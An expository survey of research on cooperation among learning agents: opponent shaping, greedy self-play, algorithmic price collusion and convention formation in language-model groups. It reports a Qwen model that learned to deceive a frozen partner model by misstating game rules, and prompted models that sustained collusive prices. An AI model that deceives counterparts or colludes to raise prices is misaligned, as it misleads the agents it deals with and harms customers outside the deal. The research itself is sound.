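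Repeated play can make cooperation the better choice, because each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates scores 30 and one that always defects scores 14.

Learners rarely find this way out by themselves. Suppose both players cooperate half of the time and value the next round at 0.9 of the current one. Cooperating loses the agent 1.5 points now. If it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by r, it gains the agent 0.9 × 3.5r = 3.15r points later. Cooperation therefore benefits the agent only if r is above 0.48, so the partner must already reciprocate strongly. Early in training, a randomly initialised partner's moves hardly depend on what the agent did. Ordinary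 updates also do little to make the partner start reciprocating, since punishing a defector benefits the partner only if the defector then changes its behaviour.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built the missing connection into the update. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the partner is about to take an ordinary learning step, Δθ₂, and maximises the agent's score after that step:

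V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇V₁,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' weights and ∇V₁ measures how the agent's score changes with the partner's weights. The second term rewards the agent for behaviour that makes the partner learn something useful to the agent. This approach is called opponent shaping. In 50 training runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. LOLA agents also reached the equilibrium in matching pennies.

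Looking ahead works in the prisoner's dilemma only because the game repeats. In a single round, the partner gains 1 + p by defecting. This gain rises as the agent cooperates more, so LOLA's extra term would push the agent further towards defection.

LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this is false when two LOLA agents train together, because each tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. The computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules it out for language models.

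### Language models become greedy too

Language models might be expected to do better than the small networks in these early experiments, because they start with norms of cooperation learned from human text. Piche and colleagues, who first posted their study in November 2025, tested this in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

- **The repeated prisoner's dilemma.** The prompt never mentioned the game's name and called the two moves A and B, so that the models couldn't simply recall the textbook answer.
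- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players see all the values. Each claims a number of every item. If the claims exceed the supply, the players share the items in proportion to their claims.
- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins by the same rule, but first each gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand and sends the other a message. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Both hands and both claims become public after the round.

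In Trust-and-Split, the pair does best if both players report their hands honestly and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. That player earns 100 points and the other earns nothing, so each averages 50 as the hands change. But if the player with the losing hand also claims all ten coins, it gains 5 points and its partner loses 50. If both players always claim all ten, each averages 27.5.

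Piche and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play, rewarding each player for its own score. All became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's score began above the score for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the other games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight from poor play to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models still reported their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins.

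Players that were each rewarded for the pair's total score learned to cooperate instead. They averaged 49.9 with each other, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which averaged 50.6. A cooperator that claimed all ten coins whenever it had the winning hand would have averaged 25, so these agents gave away more than cooperation required.

In a related experiment, Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI whose own weights stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, partly by misstating the rules. For example, when it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in one such conversation its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility of deception.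 Training against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result, though in only one run.

The experiment is a clear case of an agent learning to exploit a frozen partner's weakness. This trick would earn no reward against a partner that knows the rules of rock-paper-scissors and checks them. Both victims are 2025 models that ran at a low reasoning setting, so the experiment doesn't show that current models would accept the same lie.

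### Advantage Alignment

To train language models that reciprocate, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a cheaper form of opponent shaping from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. An action's advantage is the reward that followed it minus what the player would have earned on average. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the advantage of agent 1's action in round t with

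A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ.

The first term, A¹ₜ, is the agent's own advantage, as in ordinary training. A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round, which is positive if the partner did better than average. The sum is over the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with the discount γ giving recent rounds more weight, and is positive if the agent has been doing well. β sets the strength of everything added to the first term, and β = 0 gives ordinary training.

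Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values for the prisoner's dilemma, and the agent cooperates in round 2, which hurts it (A¹₂ = −1) and helps its partner (A²₂ = 3). If the agent's advantage in round 1 was 2, the sum is 1.8 and the total is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 1.43, so training makes cooperation more likely in that situation. If its advantage in round 1 was −2, the total is −3.43 and training makes cooperation less likely. The agent therefore learns to help its partner after good rounds and stop after bad ones, much like tit-for-tat.

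The calculation uses the partner's rewards, so both players' scores must be available during training, though the finished agent doesn't need them. Piche and colleagues made two further changes for language models. They estimated advantages by comparing several games that started from the same random draw, which removes much of the luck. They replaced the partner with an older version of the agent in half of the games.

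The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split, over eight training runs of a Qwen model.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
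| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Against a greedy agent, the Advantage Alignment agents scored only 1.3 points less than they would have by being greedy themselves. They were less fair to unconditional cooperators. The imbalance was larger in Split No-Comm, where they scored 134 points to the cooperators' 102.7. The agents learned to cooperate with partners that could retaliate and to take somewhat more from those that couldn't.

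Piche and colleagues also repeated the frozen-partner experiment with an Advantage Alignment agent in place of GPT-OSS-120B. The new learner found no way to exploit this agent and learned to cooperate. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce reliable cooperation in the two bargaining games.

Removing parts of the method showed what each one contributed. With β = 0, the agents became greedy in every run, even though they still met older versions of themselves. Without the older versions, the average in Split No-Comm fell from 111.4 to 82.7, the greedy level, while the averages in the other two games hardly changed. Without the comparison of matched games, the average in Trust-and-Split fell from 41.3 to 27.0.

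The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play. If those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 combines near-complete success with complete failure. When Piche and colleagues tried the method on Olmo 3, a model from another family, without adjusting the settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Tuning might fix this. If β is too large, an agent can also raise the added term by making its own results worse.

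*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives another reason for caution: it argues that Advantage Alignment succeeds partly because it starts with a strong bias towards cooperation. That bias helps in games where cooperation is the right answer, as it is in all three of these.

The study tests social competence more thoroughly than a self-play score does, because the agents also met greedy agents, cooperators and a new learner that had played no part in their training. But each trained agent met only agents from the run with the same number, so the 41.6 is a self-play score, and nobody knows whether Advantage Alignment agents from different runs would cooperate with each other. The study also didn't test the agents with people or in games they hadn't trained on.

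### Cooperation from a varied pool of partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without any special term in the update. Their agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents were small sequence models, which choose each move based on the whole history of the game. They played half of their games against another learner and half against a simple fixed program, without knowing which kind of partner they had. The program was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

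Agents trained in this mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other. Agents trained only with another learner ended up defecting against each other, as did agents that trained in the mixed pool but received a label identifying each partner.

Weis and colleagues traced the cause in stages. An agent that played many different programs learned to work out its partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. They then froze such an agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned extortion, rewarding the first just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other into cooperating more. The label prevented this because an agent that already knows its partner has no need to adapt during the game, so its partner can't shape its behaviour.

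This addresses the difficulty of learning reciprocity through ordinary updates. Punishing a partner increases an agent's reward only if the partner changes its behavior, and a partner that adapts within the game does so soon enough to affect the reward of the agent that punished it.

The result seems to conflict with Piche and colleagues' finding that adding older versions of an agent doesn't prevent greed when β = 0. A likely explanation is that older versions of a greedy agent are mostly greedy too, so the same response is best against all of them. Random programs include some that reward cooperation and some that don't, so an agent has to find out which kind it has met. But the two studies used different models and training methods, and nobody has yet shown that the mixed pool works for language models in a game like Trust-and-Split.

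### Simulated price-setters before language models

Economists had already found learners that cooperate without any special training. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that repeatedly set prices for similar products. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. For every situation s and price a, the algorithm updates its estimate Q(s, a) after each period:

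Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [profit + δ · max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s is the pair of prices from the previous period, s′ is the new pair, α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. With 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 entries. The algorithm usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes picks one at random, less often over time. The rival's random choices change the values the algorithm estimates, and learning settled only when random choices had almost stopped, after 850,000 periods on average in a typical setting.

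The usual measure of the result compares average profit with two benchmarks:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Competitive profit is what the firms earn at the equilibrium of a single round, and monopoly profit is what they could earn by acting as one firm. The algorithms reached a Δ between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the learning settings. In one representative setting, Δ was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

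High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the algorithms might have failed to learn that cutting prices is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues started both firms at a price of 1.78, forced one to cut its price for one period, and watched how the other responded. The rival cut its price by about 13%, and in most cases prices returned to their original level within five to seven periods. The firm that cut first lost money by doing so in more than 95% of cases. Without being instructed to, the algorithms had learned to punish a price cut and then return to high prices.

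These two algorithms had learned together, like the Hanabi partners that scored well only with each other. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) took algorithms from separate runs of the same method and put them in one market. Δ fell from between 0.70 and 0.87 in training to about 0, the competitive level. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but support it with different punishments. When algorithms from different pairs met, their responses to each other's moves led both away from that price.

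The algorithms regained high profits if they kept learning, but only after a very long time. The original training had taken more than 2 million rounds on average, so relearning in a real market would probably be impractical. When the new rival's costs also differed from those of the training rival, Δ fell by 72% on average.

Eschenbaum and colleagues did find a way to keep prices high when the algorithms faced new rivals. They gave each algorithm only its own last price as input. At higher cost levels, these algorithms still learned to price above the competitive level, and they did equally well with rivals from other runs. But an algorithm without access to its rival's price can't punish a price cut. The algorithms had learned only to price high, which isn't collusion by the standard of Calvano and colleagues.

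### Language models as price-setters

Those studies are now mainly of historical interest, because Q-learning starts with no knowledge and needs hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. Language models can set prices from written instructions, without any training in the market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Fish and colleagues placed GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market and told them to maximise long-run profit, prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen periods.

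Lee extended this market to four firms and ran it in September 2026 with four inexpensive models, called through their providers' interfaces. When all four firms used the same model, Δ averaged 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.24 for a DeepSeek model and −0.15 for GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 nano's negative value came from overpricing rather than fierce competition. Its prices averaged 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and drove away so many customers that the firms lost profit.

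In four of the 20 Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, the opening price of every Gemini firm. At that price, each firm earned less than half of the competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, though the price they had coordinated on was bad for both them and their customers.

Across all markets, Δ averaged 0.31 when firms used different models and 0.40 when they all used the same one, a difference that could be due to chance. A market with two Gemini firms and two Claude firms reached 0.92, higher than in markets with only one of those models, while a market with one firm of each model reached 0.02. So these models' tendency to price high doesn't depend on competing against copies of themselves, though it disappears with some combinations of models.

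Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied other differences between firms, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to value long-term profit raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% when one valued only immediate profit, and 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. When an agent faced a Q-learning rival, the increase was 2% if the rival had stopped learning and 8% if it was still learning. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed the increase, which was 21%, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed.

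None of these agents was trained in the market, so their behaviour reflects their general training and the prompt. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) studied what market training teaches. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, using reinforcement learning with three kinds of partner: copies of itself, a program that copied the agent's last price, and a program that cheated by undercutting.

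To find out what the agents had learned, the researchers copied a running market and forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10%. They then compared the other firm's next price with its price in the original market. Both markets used the same random draws, so any difference came from the cut. A response of 1 means that the other firm matched the cut in full. A firm that maximised only its current profit would have a response of about 0.4. The table shows the first training run of each kind, with each agent playing against a copy of itself.

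| Training partner | Price index (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | Profit index | Response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Program that copied its last price | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Program that undercut it | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

In self-play, the agent learned to charge its cost plus half a unit, whatever its rival did. This happened to be close to the competitive price. The agent kept the half-unit markup when Tran and Yu multiplied all the prices by ten, although the competitive markup was then ten times as large.

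The other two agents earned the same profit for different reasons. The one trained with the copying program learned that cutting its price reduced its own profit, so it kept its price high. But it never punished other firms for cutting theirs, so a firm that undercut it would gain. The one trained with the cheating program learned to match cuts, which made a large enough cut unprofitable. This result was fragile, since a 10% cut lost money in only four of nine runs. None of the agents learned to start a price war with the cheater, although it would have been profitable, because they almost never tried one during training.

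As in the other experiments, the training partner determined what the agent learned. Copies that never cheated gave it no practice in dealing with cheats. For the same reason, an agent's score with its own copy doesn't show whether it can defend its price, since the profit index is 0.96 whether it can or not.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

A higher joint score is better in Trust-and-Split because only the two players are affected, but a market also has customers. Under Lee's demand formula, raising all four prices from the competitive level of 1.33 to the monopoly level of 2.05 increases the firms' combined profit by 0.48 per period and costs customers 0.66. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from 1.7% to 23.7%.

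The same behaviour can therefore be a failure in one setting and desirable in another. Greedy self-play agents wasted almost half of the available points in Trust-and-Split. Tran and Yu's self-play agents also failed to learn reciprocity, but they set nearly competitive prices, which benefited customers. A cross-play score doesn't distinguish these cases, because J(a, b) counts only the rewards of the agents playing. An agent that could keep prices high with any new rival would count as socially competent in the sense of skill with partners, as would a good organiser of a human cartel. Whether that skill is welcome depends on how it affects other people. The score leaves out their losses, so researchers need to measure them separately.

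Researchers disagree about whether it also matters how the prices stay high. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers regardless of the process behind them, and that nobody can yet determine a language model's strategy by examining its internals. Tran and Yu reply, in effect, that forced price cuts reveal the strategy through the agents' behavior, and that the remedy depends on that strategy. Their case is strong for predicting what happens next. One new competitor willing to undercut can bring the price down if nobody punishes price cuts, but may not if the agents match every cut. The agents' notes are a poor substitute for this test, since most of the prompted models that mentioned price wars in their notes never started one.

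*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes addressing the second case by adding a penalty to the learning rule, so that high prices sustained by threats of punishment are no longer a stable result of training. This might not help with Lee's Claude and Gemini firms. They kept prices high even though, after the first 30 periods, they responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about one time in five. The penalty would also be a poor choice for Trust-and-Split, where the threat of punishment stops a greedy partner from taking everything.

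## Experiments on how conventions form in groups of language models

The agents in this section are language models with fixed weights. Before every move, each one receives a prompt that lists its most recent interactions, and its behaviour changes only because the list changes. A group can therefore settle on a convention without any training, and would lose it if someone deleted the lists.

Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested how much agreement depends on showing agents their past interactions. Groups of ten agents chose among ten invented labels over 200 rounds. When the prompts contained no past interactions, none of 45 runs ended in agreement. When the prompts included the last 3 or 10 interactions, all 90 runs reached complete agreement at some point, but it didn't always last. Groups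 of Qwen2.5-14B agents still agreed at the end in only 6 of 18 runs, while each of the other four models did so in 17 or 18.

### The naming game

In the naming game, members of a group meet in pairs and try to use the same word. A single word is a much simpler convention than the shortened codes that agents develop in longer exchanges, or the slang that spreads in simulated towns, but it makes the process easy to follow. The classic model comes from *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, a 2006 paper by Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues. Its agents are simple programs, each with a list of words that starts empty:

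1. Two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer's list contains the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it.

The group settles on one word even though no agent sees what the whole group is doing. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the number of interactions needed to reach agreement grows as N^(3/2) for a group of N agents, so a group four times as large needs eight times as many.

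*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) replaced these programs with language models. Two agents meet and each choose a letter at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. The prompt gives the rules, the agent's last few interactions and its score, and lists the available letters in random order. It describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a group.

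A group of four agents choosing between two letters, Q and M, shows how agreement can arise. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 chose each letter after every likely short history. With no history, it chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from an even split. It almost always repeated its letter after a match and switched to its partner's after a mismatch.

Suppose agents 1 and 3 start with the letter Q, and agents 2 and 4 with M. Agent 1 meets agent 2, and agent 3 meets agent 4. Both pairs mismatch, so all four agents switch letters. If agent 1 then meets agent 4, and agent 2 meets agent 3, both pairs mismatch again. The table shows what Llama 3.1 does next.

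| Agent | First interaction | Second interaction | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 55% |
| 2 | Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 85% |
| 3 | Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 55% |
| 4 | Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 85% |

The histories favour neither letter, since swapping M and Q in agent 1's history gives agent 2's. If the model treated the letters alike, agents 2 and 4 would choose M 45% of the time, but the actual figure is 85%. All four agents are more likely to choose M than Q. The chance that they all choose M next is 0.549² × 0.848², or 22%, compared with 0.5% for Q. Once they all choose M, every meeting is a match, and each match adds another M to their histories.

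### Biases that single agents don't show

In their main experiments, Flint Ashery and colleagues used groups of 24 agents that chose among ten letters and remembered their last five interactions. With three of the four models, the groups agreed on a letter within 15 population rounds (a population round has as many interactions as the group has agents), or about 360 interactions. Groups of agents running Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Llama 3 groups also reached agreement when they had 200 agents, and when they could choose from all 26 letters.

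Any two agents in these groups could meet, but in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), each of 16 agents had only three fixed neighbours. Centralised networks, including those with tightly knit clusters, kept more letters in use than decentralised ones. A longer memory made the centralised networks settle sooner, but their agents stayed divided.

Some letters became the convention much more often than others. With the whole alphabet available, groups of Llama 3 agents always chose A, which single agents already strongly preferred. But groups also favoured letters that single agents didn't, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call a collective bias. They studied this bias with the letters Q and M, then tested how firmly groups held to each letter. After a group had agreed on one letter, the researchers had some agents always say the other, and looked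 for the smallest number of these committed agents that could convert the rest.

| Model | First moves choosing M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
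| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The bias is clear for the three Llama models. The evidence for Claude is weaker, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The bias also varies with the options. Groups of Llama 3 chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24.

Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. For the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. The Llama 3 figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because those groups were larger and had a memory of only three interactions, and each test was run three times instead of ten.

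### Larger groups leave less to chance

The same lead author extended this work to words with social meaning. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested eleven word pairs with four models. In groups of 24 agents based on Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o, interaction affected the initial preference in three ways:

- **Amplified.** Single agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups chose it more often still.
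- **Created.** Single agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- **Reversed.** Single agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups favoured "gay".

The word a group settled on also depended on the model. Groups based on Qwen's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4 chose "her" over "his", while groups based on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 chose "his". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference.

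Running a language model for thousands of agents would be too expensive, so Flint and colleagues simulated the agents using a table of the model's word choices. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 histories. The table recorded the model's probability of choosing each word after each history, and the simulated agents chose words using these probabilities. Simulated groups behaved much like groups of real models.

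The table describes a single model queried on its own, yet it is enough to reproduce what the group does. This qualifies the lead author's claim about the original study in a City St George's press release, *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, that "what they do together can't be reduced to what they do alone". The claim does hold for an agent's first move, which doesn't reveal the group's bias.

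In the simulations, the favoured word won more often as groups grew. Above a certain size, it won every time the group agreed on a word. That size was two agents when Llama 3.1 agents chose between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 when QwQ-32B agents chose between "Black" and "White". The reversal from "straight" to "gay" in Llama 3.1 appeared only in groups of six or more.

In a small group, a few early matches can fill most agents' memories with the less favoured word. In a large group, such accidents average out. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large group with a mean-field equation, which follows the share of agents with each history instead of individual agents:

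dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with history k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i has history k after meeting an agent with history j. The first term represents agents that leave history k, and the second represents those that arrive at it. The equation contains no randomness, so a group that starts with empty histories always develops in the same way, usually towards agreement on the favoured word. For some word pairs, agreement on the other word would also be stable, but groups that start with empty histories don't reach it. The equation also accounts for two exceptions, "old" versus "young" and "less" versus "more", where large groups of Llama 3.1 often failed to agree.

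These results differ from self-play, where the convention each training run learns depends on chance. Two large groups of the same model would settle on the same word because they share the same bias. They could then coordinate even if they had no skill at working with unfamiliar agents, whereas a group of GPT-4o and a group of QwQ-32B would fail because one would use "his" and the other "her". *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that group size can determine whether the shared word counts as a norm, because groups larger than the threshold never reach the alternative from the same starting conditions.

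### The pull of the majority and the built-in bias

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups without pairs, rewards or individual memory. Each of 50 agents holds one of two opinions, A or B. At each step, one agent sees a list of all the others' current opinions and states its own. Let m be the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. The agent chooses A with probability

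P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The parameter β sets how closely an agent follows the majority, with larger values meaning it follows more closely. The parameter h is the model's built-in bias, which is positive if the model favours A and negative if it favours B. De Marzo and colleagues fitted this formula to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and it described almost all of them well.

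Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. If the others are evenly split, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. If 90% of the others support B, it chooses A 6% of the time. That is less than the 10% who support A, so support for A shrinks and the group stays with B despite the bias toward A. With a stronger bias of h = 0.4, the agent would choose A 17% of the time in the same situation, and support for A would grow until A became the majority choice.

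The boundary between these outcomes has an exact formula. A group can stay stuck with the opinion it is biased against if β is greater than 1 and the size of h is less than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. By this criterion, groups of Gemma 3 27B could become stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on about 60% and GPT-5 mini on about 30%. The Gemini and GPT models ran with little or no reasoning. De Marzo and colleagues checked the formula by starting groups with 95% support for the opinion they were biased against, and it correctly predicted which groups stayed there and which recovered.

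A temporary minority can also have a lasting effect. Groups of Gemma 3 agents normally favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50, the group switched to that opinion and kept it after the added agents were removed. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 added agents had no lasting effect.

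De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups "misaligned", meaning that they hold the opposite of the opinion they would choose from an even start. This applies equally to cats versus dogs, one of their 100 pairs. The experiment shows that a group can override its members' preferences, but whether that does harm depends on the opinion.

### Whether the models already knew the game

Language models have probably been trained on some of the decades of research on naming games and coordination. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents in Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiments may simply have reproduced what was in that research. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after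 a match. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code makes agents keep the last word that matched, which favours agreement from the start. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that it explains how two agents agree but not how a whole group does. Later experiments by Saab and Abdallah and by Flint and colleagues provide a stronger answer, because agents forgot only their oldest interactions and groups still converged.

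On the models' prior knowledge, the reply makes three main points:

- When asked, every tested model said that the game had two players. If agents had simply repeated their first successful letter, as the models recommended for two players, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed.
- Committed minorities overturned established conventions, although the textbook advice is to keep a convention that works.
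- Llama 3.1 groups left an agreed letter without outside pressure, which no known script for the game predicts.

The reply makes a good case that the models weren't following a memorised path to a particular result, but it doesn't show where their habits in each meeting came from. The models may have worked out from the payoffs that they should copy a partner after a mismatch, or recalled this from descriptions of similar games. Flint Ashery and colleagues consider such recall harmless, and it is for their question, which was whether purely local choices can produce agreement across a group. It matters more for social competence, since an agent that relies on a recalled habit may apply it where it doesn't help.

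Barrie and Törnberg say that a convincing test would need either a completely new game or control over the training data. The clearest version would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on data without any text about coordination games, and compare how groups of each behave. If both groups converged in the same way, recall of that text wouldn't explain it.

An easier test is to reverse the payoffs, so that agents gain by choosing different names. Agents that follow the payoffs should then stop matching. Bin Tareaf (2026) ran this test in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* and reports that the tendency to form conventions didn't reverse. Bin Tareaf counts this as a sign of robustness, but it fits Barrie and Törnberg's objection at least as well. However, a model's ability to name the experiment when asked didn't predict its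 behaviour, so explicit recognition doesn't seem to drive the results.

### Comparisons with people

Bin Tareaf compared twelve small open models with published results from human experiments. The naming game again had 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. A group counted as having a convention once at least 95% of its last 50 interactions matched. With ten of the twelve models, groups usually formed a convention, as groups of people do.

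Six models met this criterion after 50 interactions, the minimum possible. Five of them had matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. All agents had received the names in the same order, so Bin Tareaf repeated the experiment with the names in a separate random order for each agent. Those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions. They still converged on the same name, which suggests that they shared a preference for the name itself as well as using its position. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, took 14 to 24 times as long as before and converged in only two of three runs.

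Even with shuffled names, the language models that converged did so 2 to 28 times faster than the classic naming-game model, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. The classic model is a simple program, so this doesn't show that the language models were faster than people. The size of the advantage may depend on how researchers implement that program. In the experiments of Flint Ashery and colleagues, the classic model closely tracked the language models, most of which agreed within about 360 interactions.

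The committed minority needed to overturn a convention also differed from the human figure, which Bin Tareaf gives as 21 to 25%. Of the seven models with a measurable threshold, two needed 20% and five needed 30% or more. The gap between 20% and 21% means little in a group of 24, where one agent is about 4%, but the other five thresholds are clearly higher than the human figure. Bin Tareaf also describes a single run in which six committed agents converted a group of Qwen3-32B agents within 162 interactions. The run was chosen because the group converged, so it illustrates the process but adds no evidence about how often it happens.

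Small changes to the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. Writing an agent's character description as a table instead of a sentence stopped Phi-3 from forming conventions. Llama 3.1 8B never formed one under standard conditions but always did when its agents had a self-interested character. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

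### Partners from outside the group

When a group converges on a convention, its agents have learned to coordinate with the partners they have interacted with. In most of these experiments, those partners are also copies of the same model, so the group's success rate, like a self-play score, doesn't show how well the agents would coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

Groups that mix different models are a harder test, and the results vary. Saab and Abdallah found that some mixed groups stayed divided even though their members met often and copies of each model could agree among themselves. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), which tested seven model families, reports that mixed groups do agree, but mainly because the weaker model adopts the stronger model's convention.

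Experiments that combine people and language models have also had mixed results. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), partners exchanged descriptions over repeated rounds. Pairs of people developed shared wording, and so did pairs of language models, but pairs of one person and one model consistently failed to. A new prompt made the model's messages about as short as a person's, but mixed pairs still shared fewer words and made more mistakes than human pairs. *Shaping Shared Languages* reports that people and language models did develop reliable artificial vocabularies in a different communication game. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that the outcome in mixed groups doesn't change steadily as the share of AI agents rises, which makes it hard to predict from groups made up only of people or only of models.

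The habits that help a group reach agreement may even work badly between two strangers. Suppose two Llama 3.1 agents with no history start with different letters and keep meeting each other. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured a 95% chance that each will switch to the other's letter, so that they mismatch again. If they do, their chance of matching on the third attempt is 53%, barely better than if both chose at random.

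## Experiments on how agents' messages drift from human language

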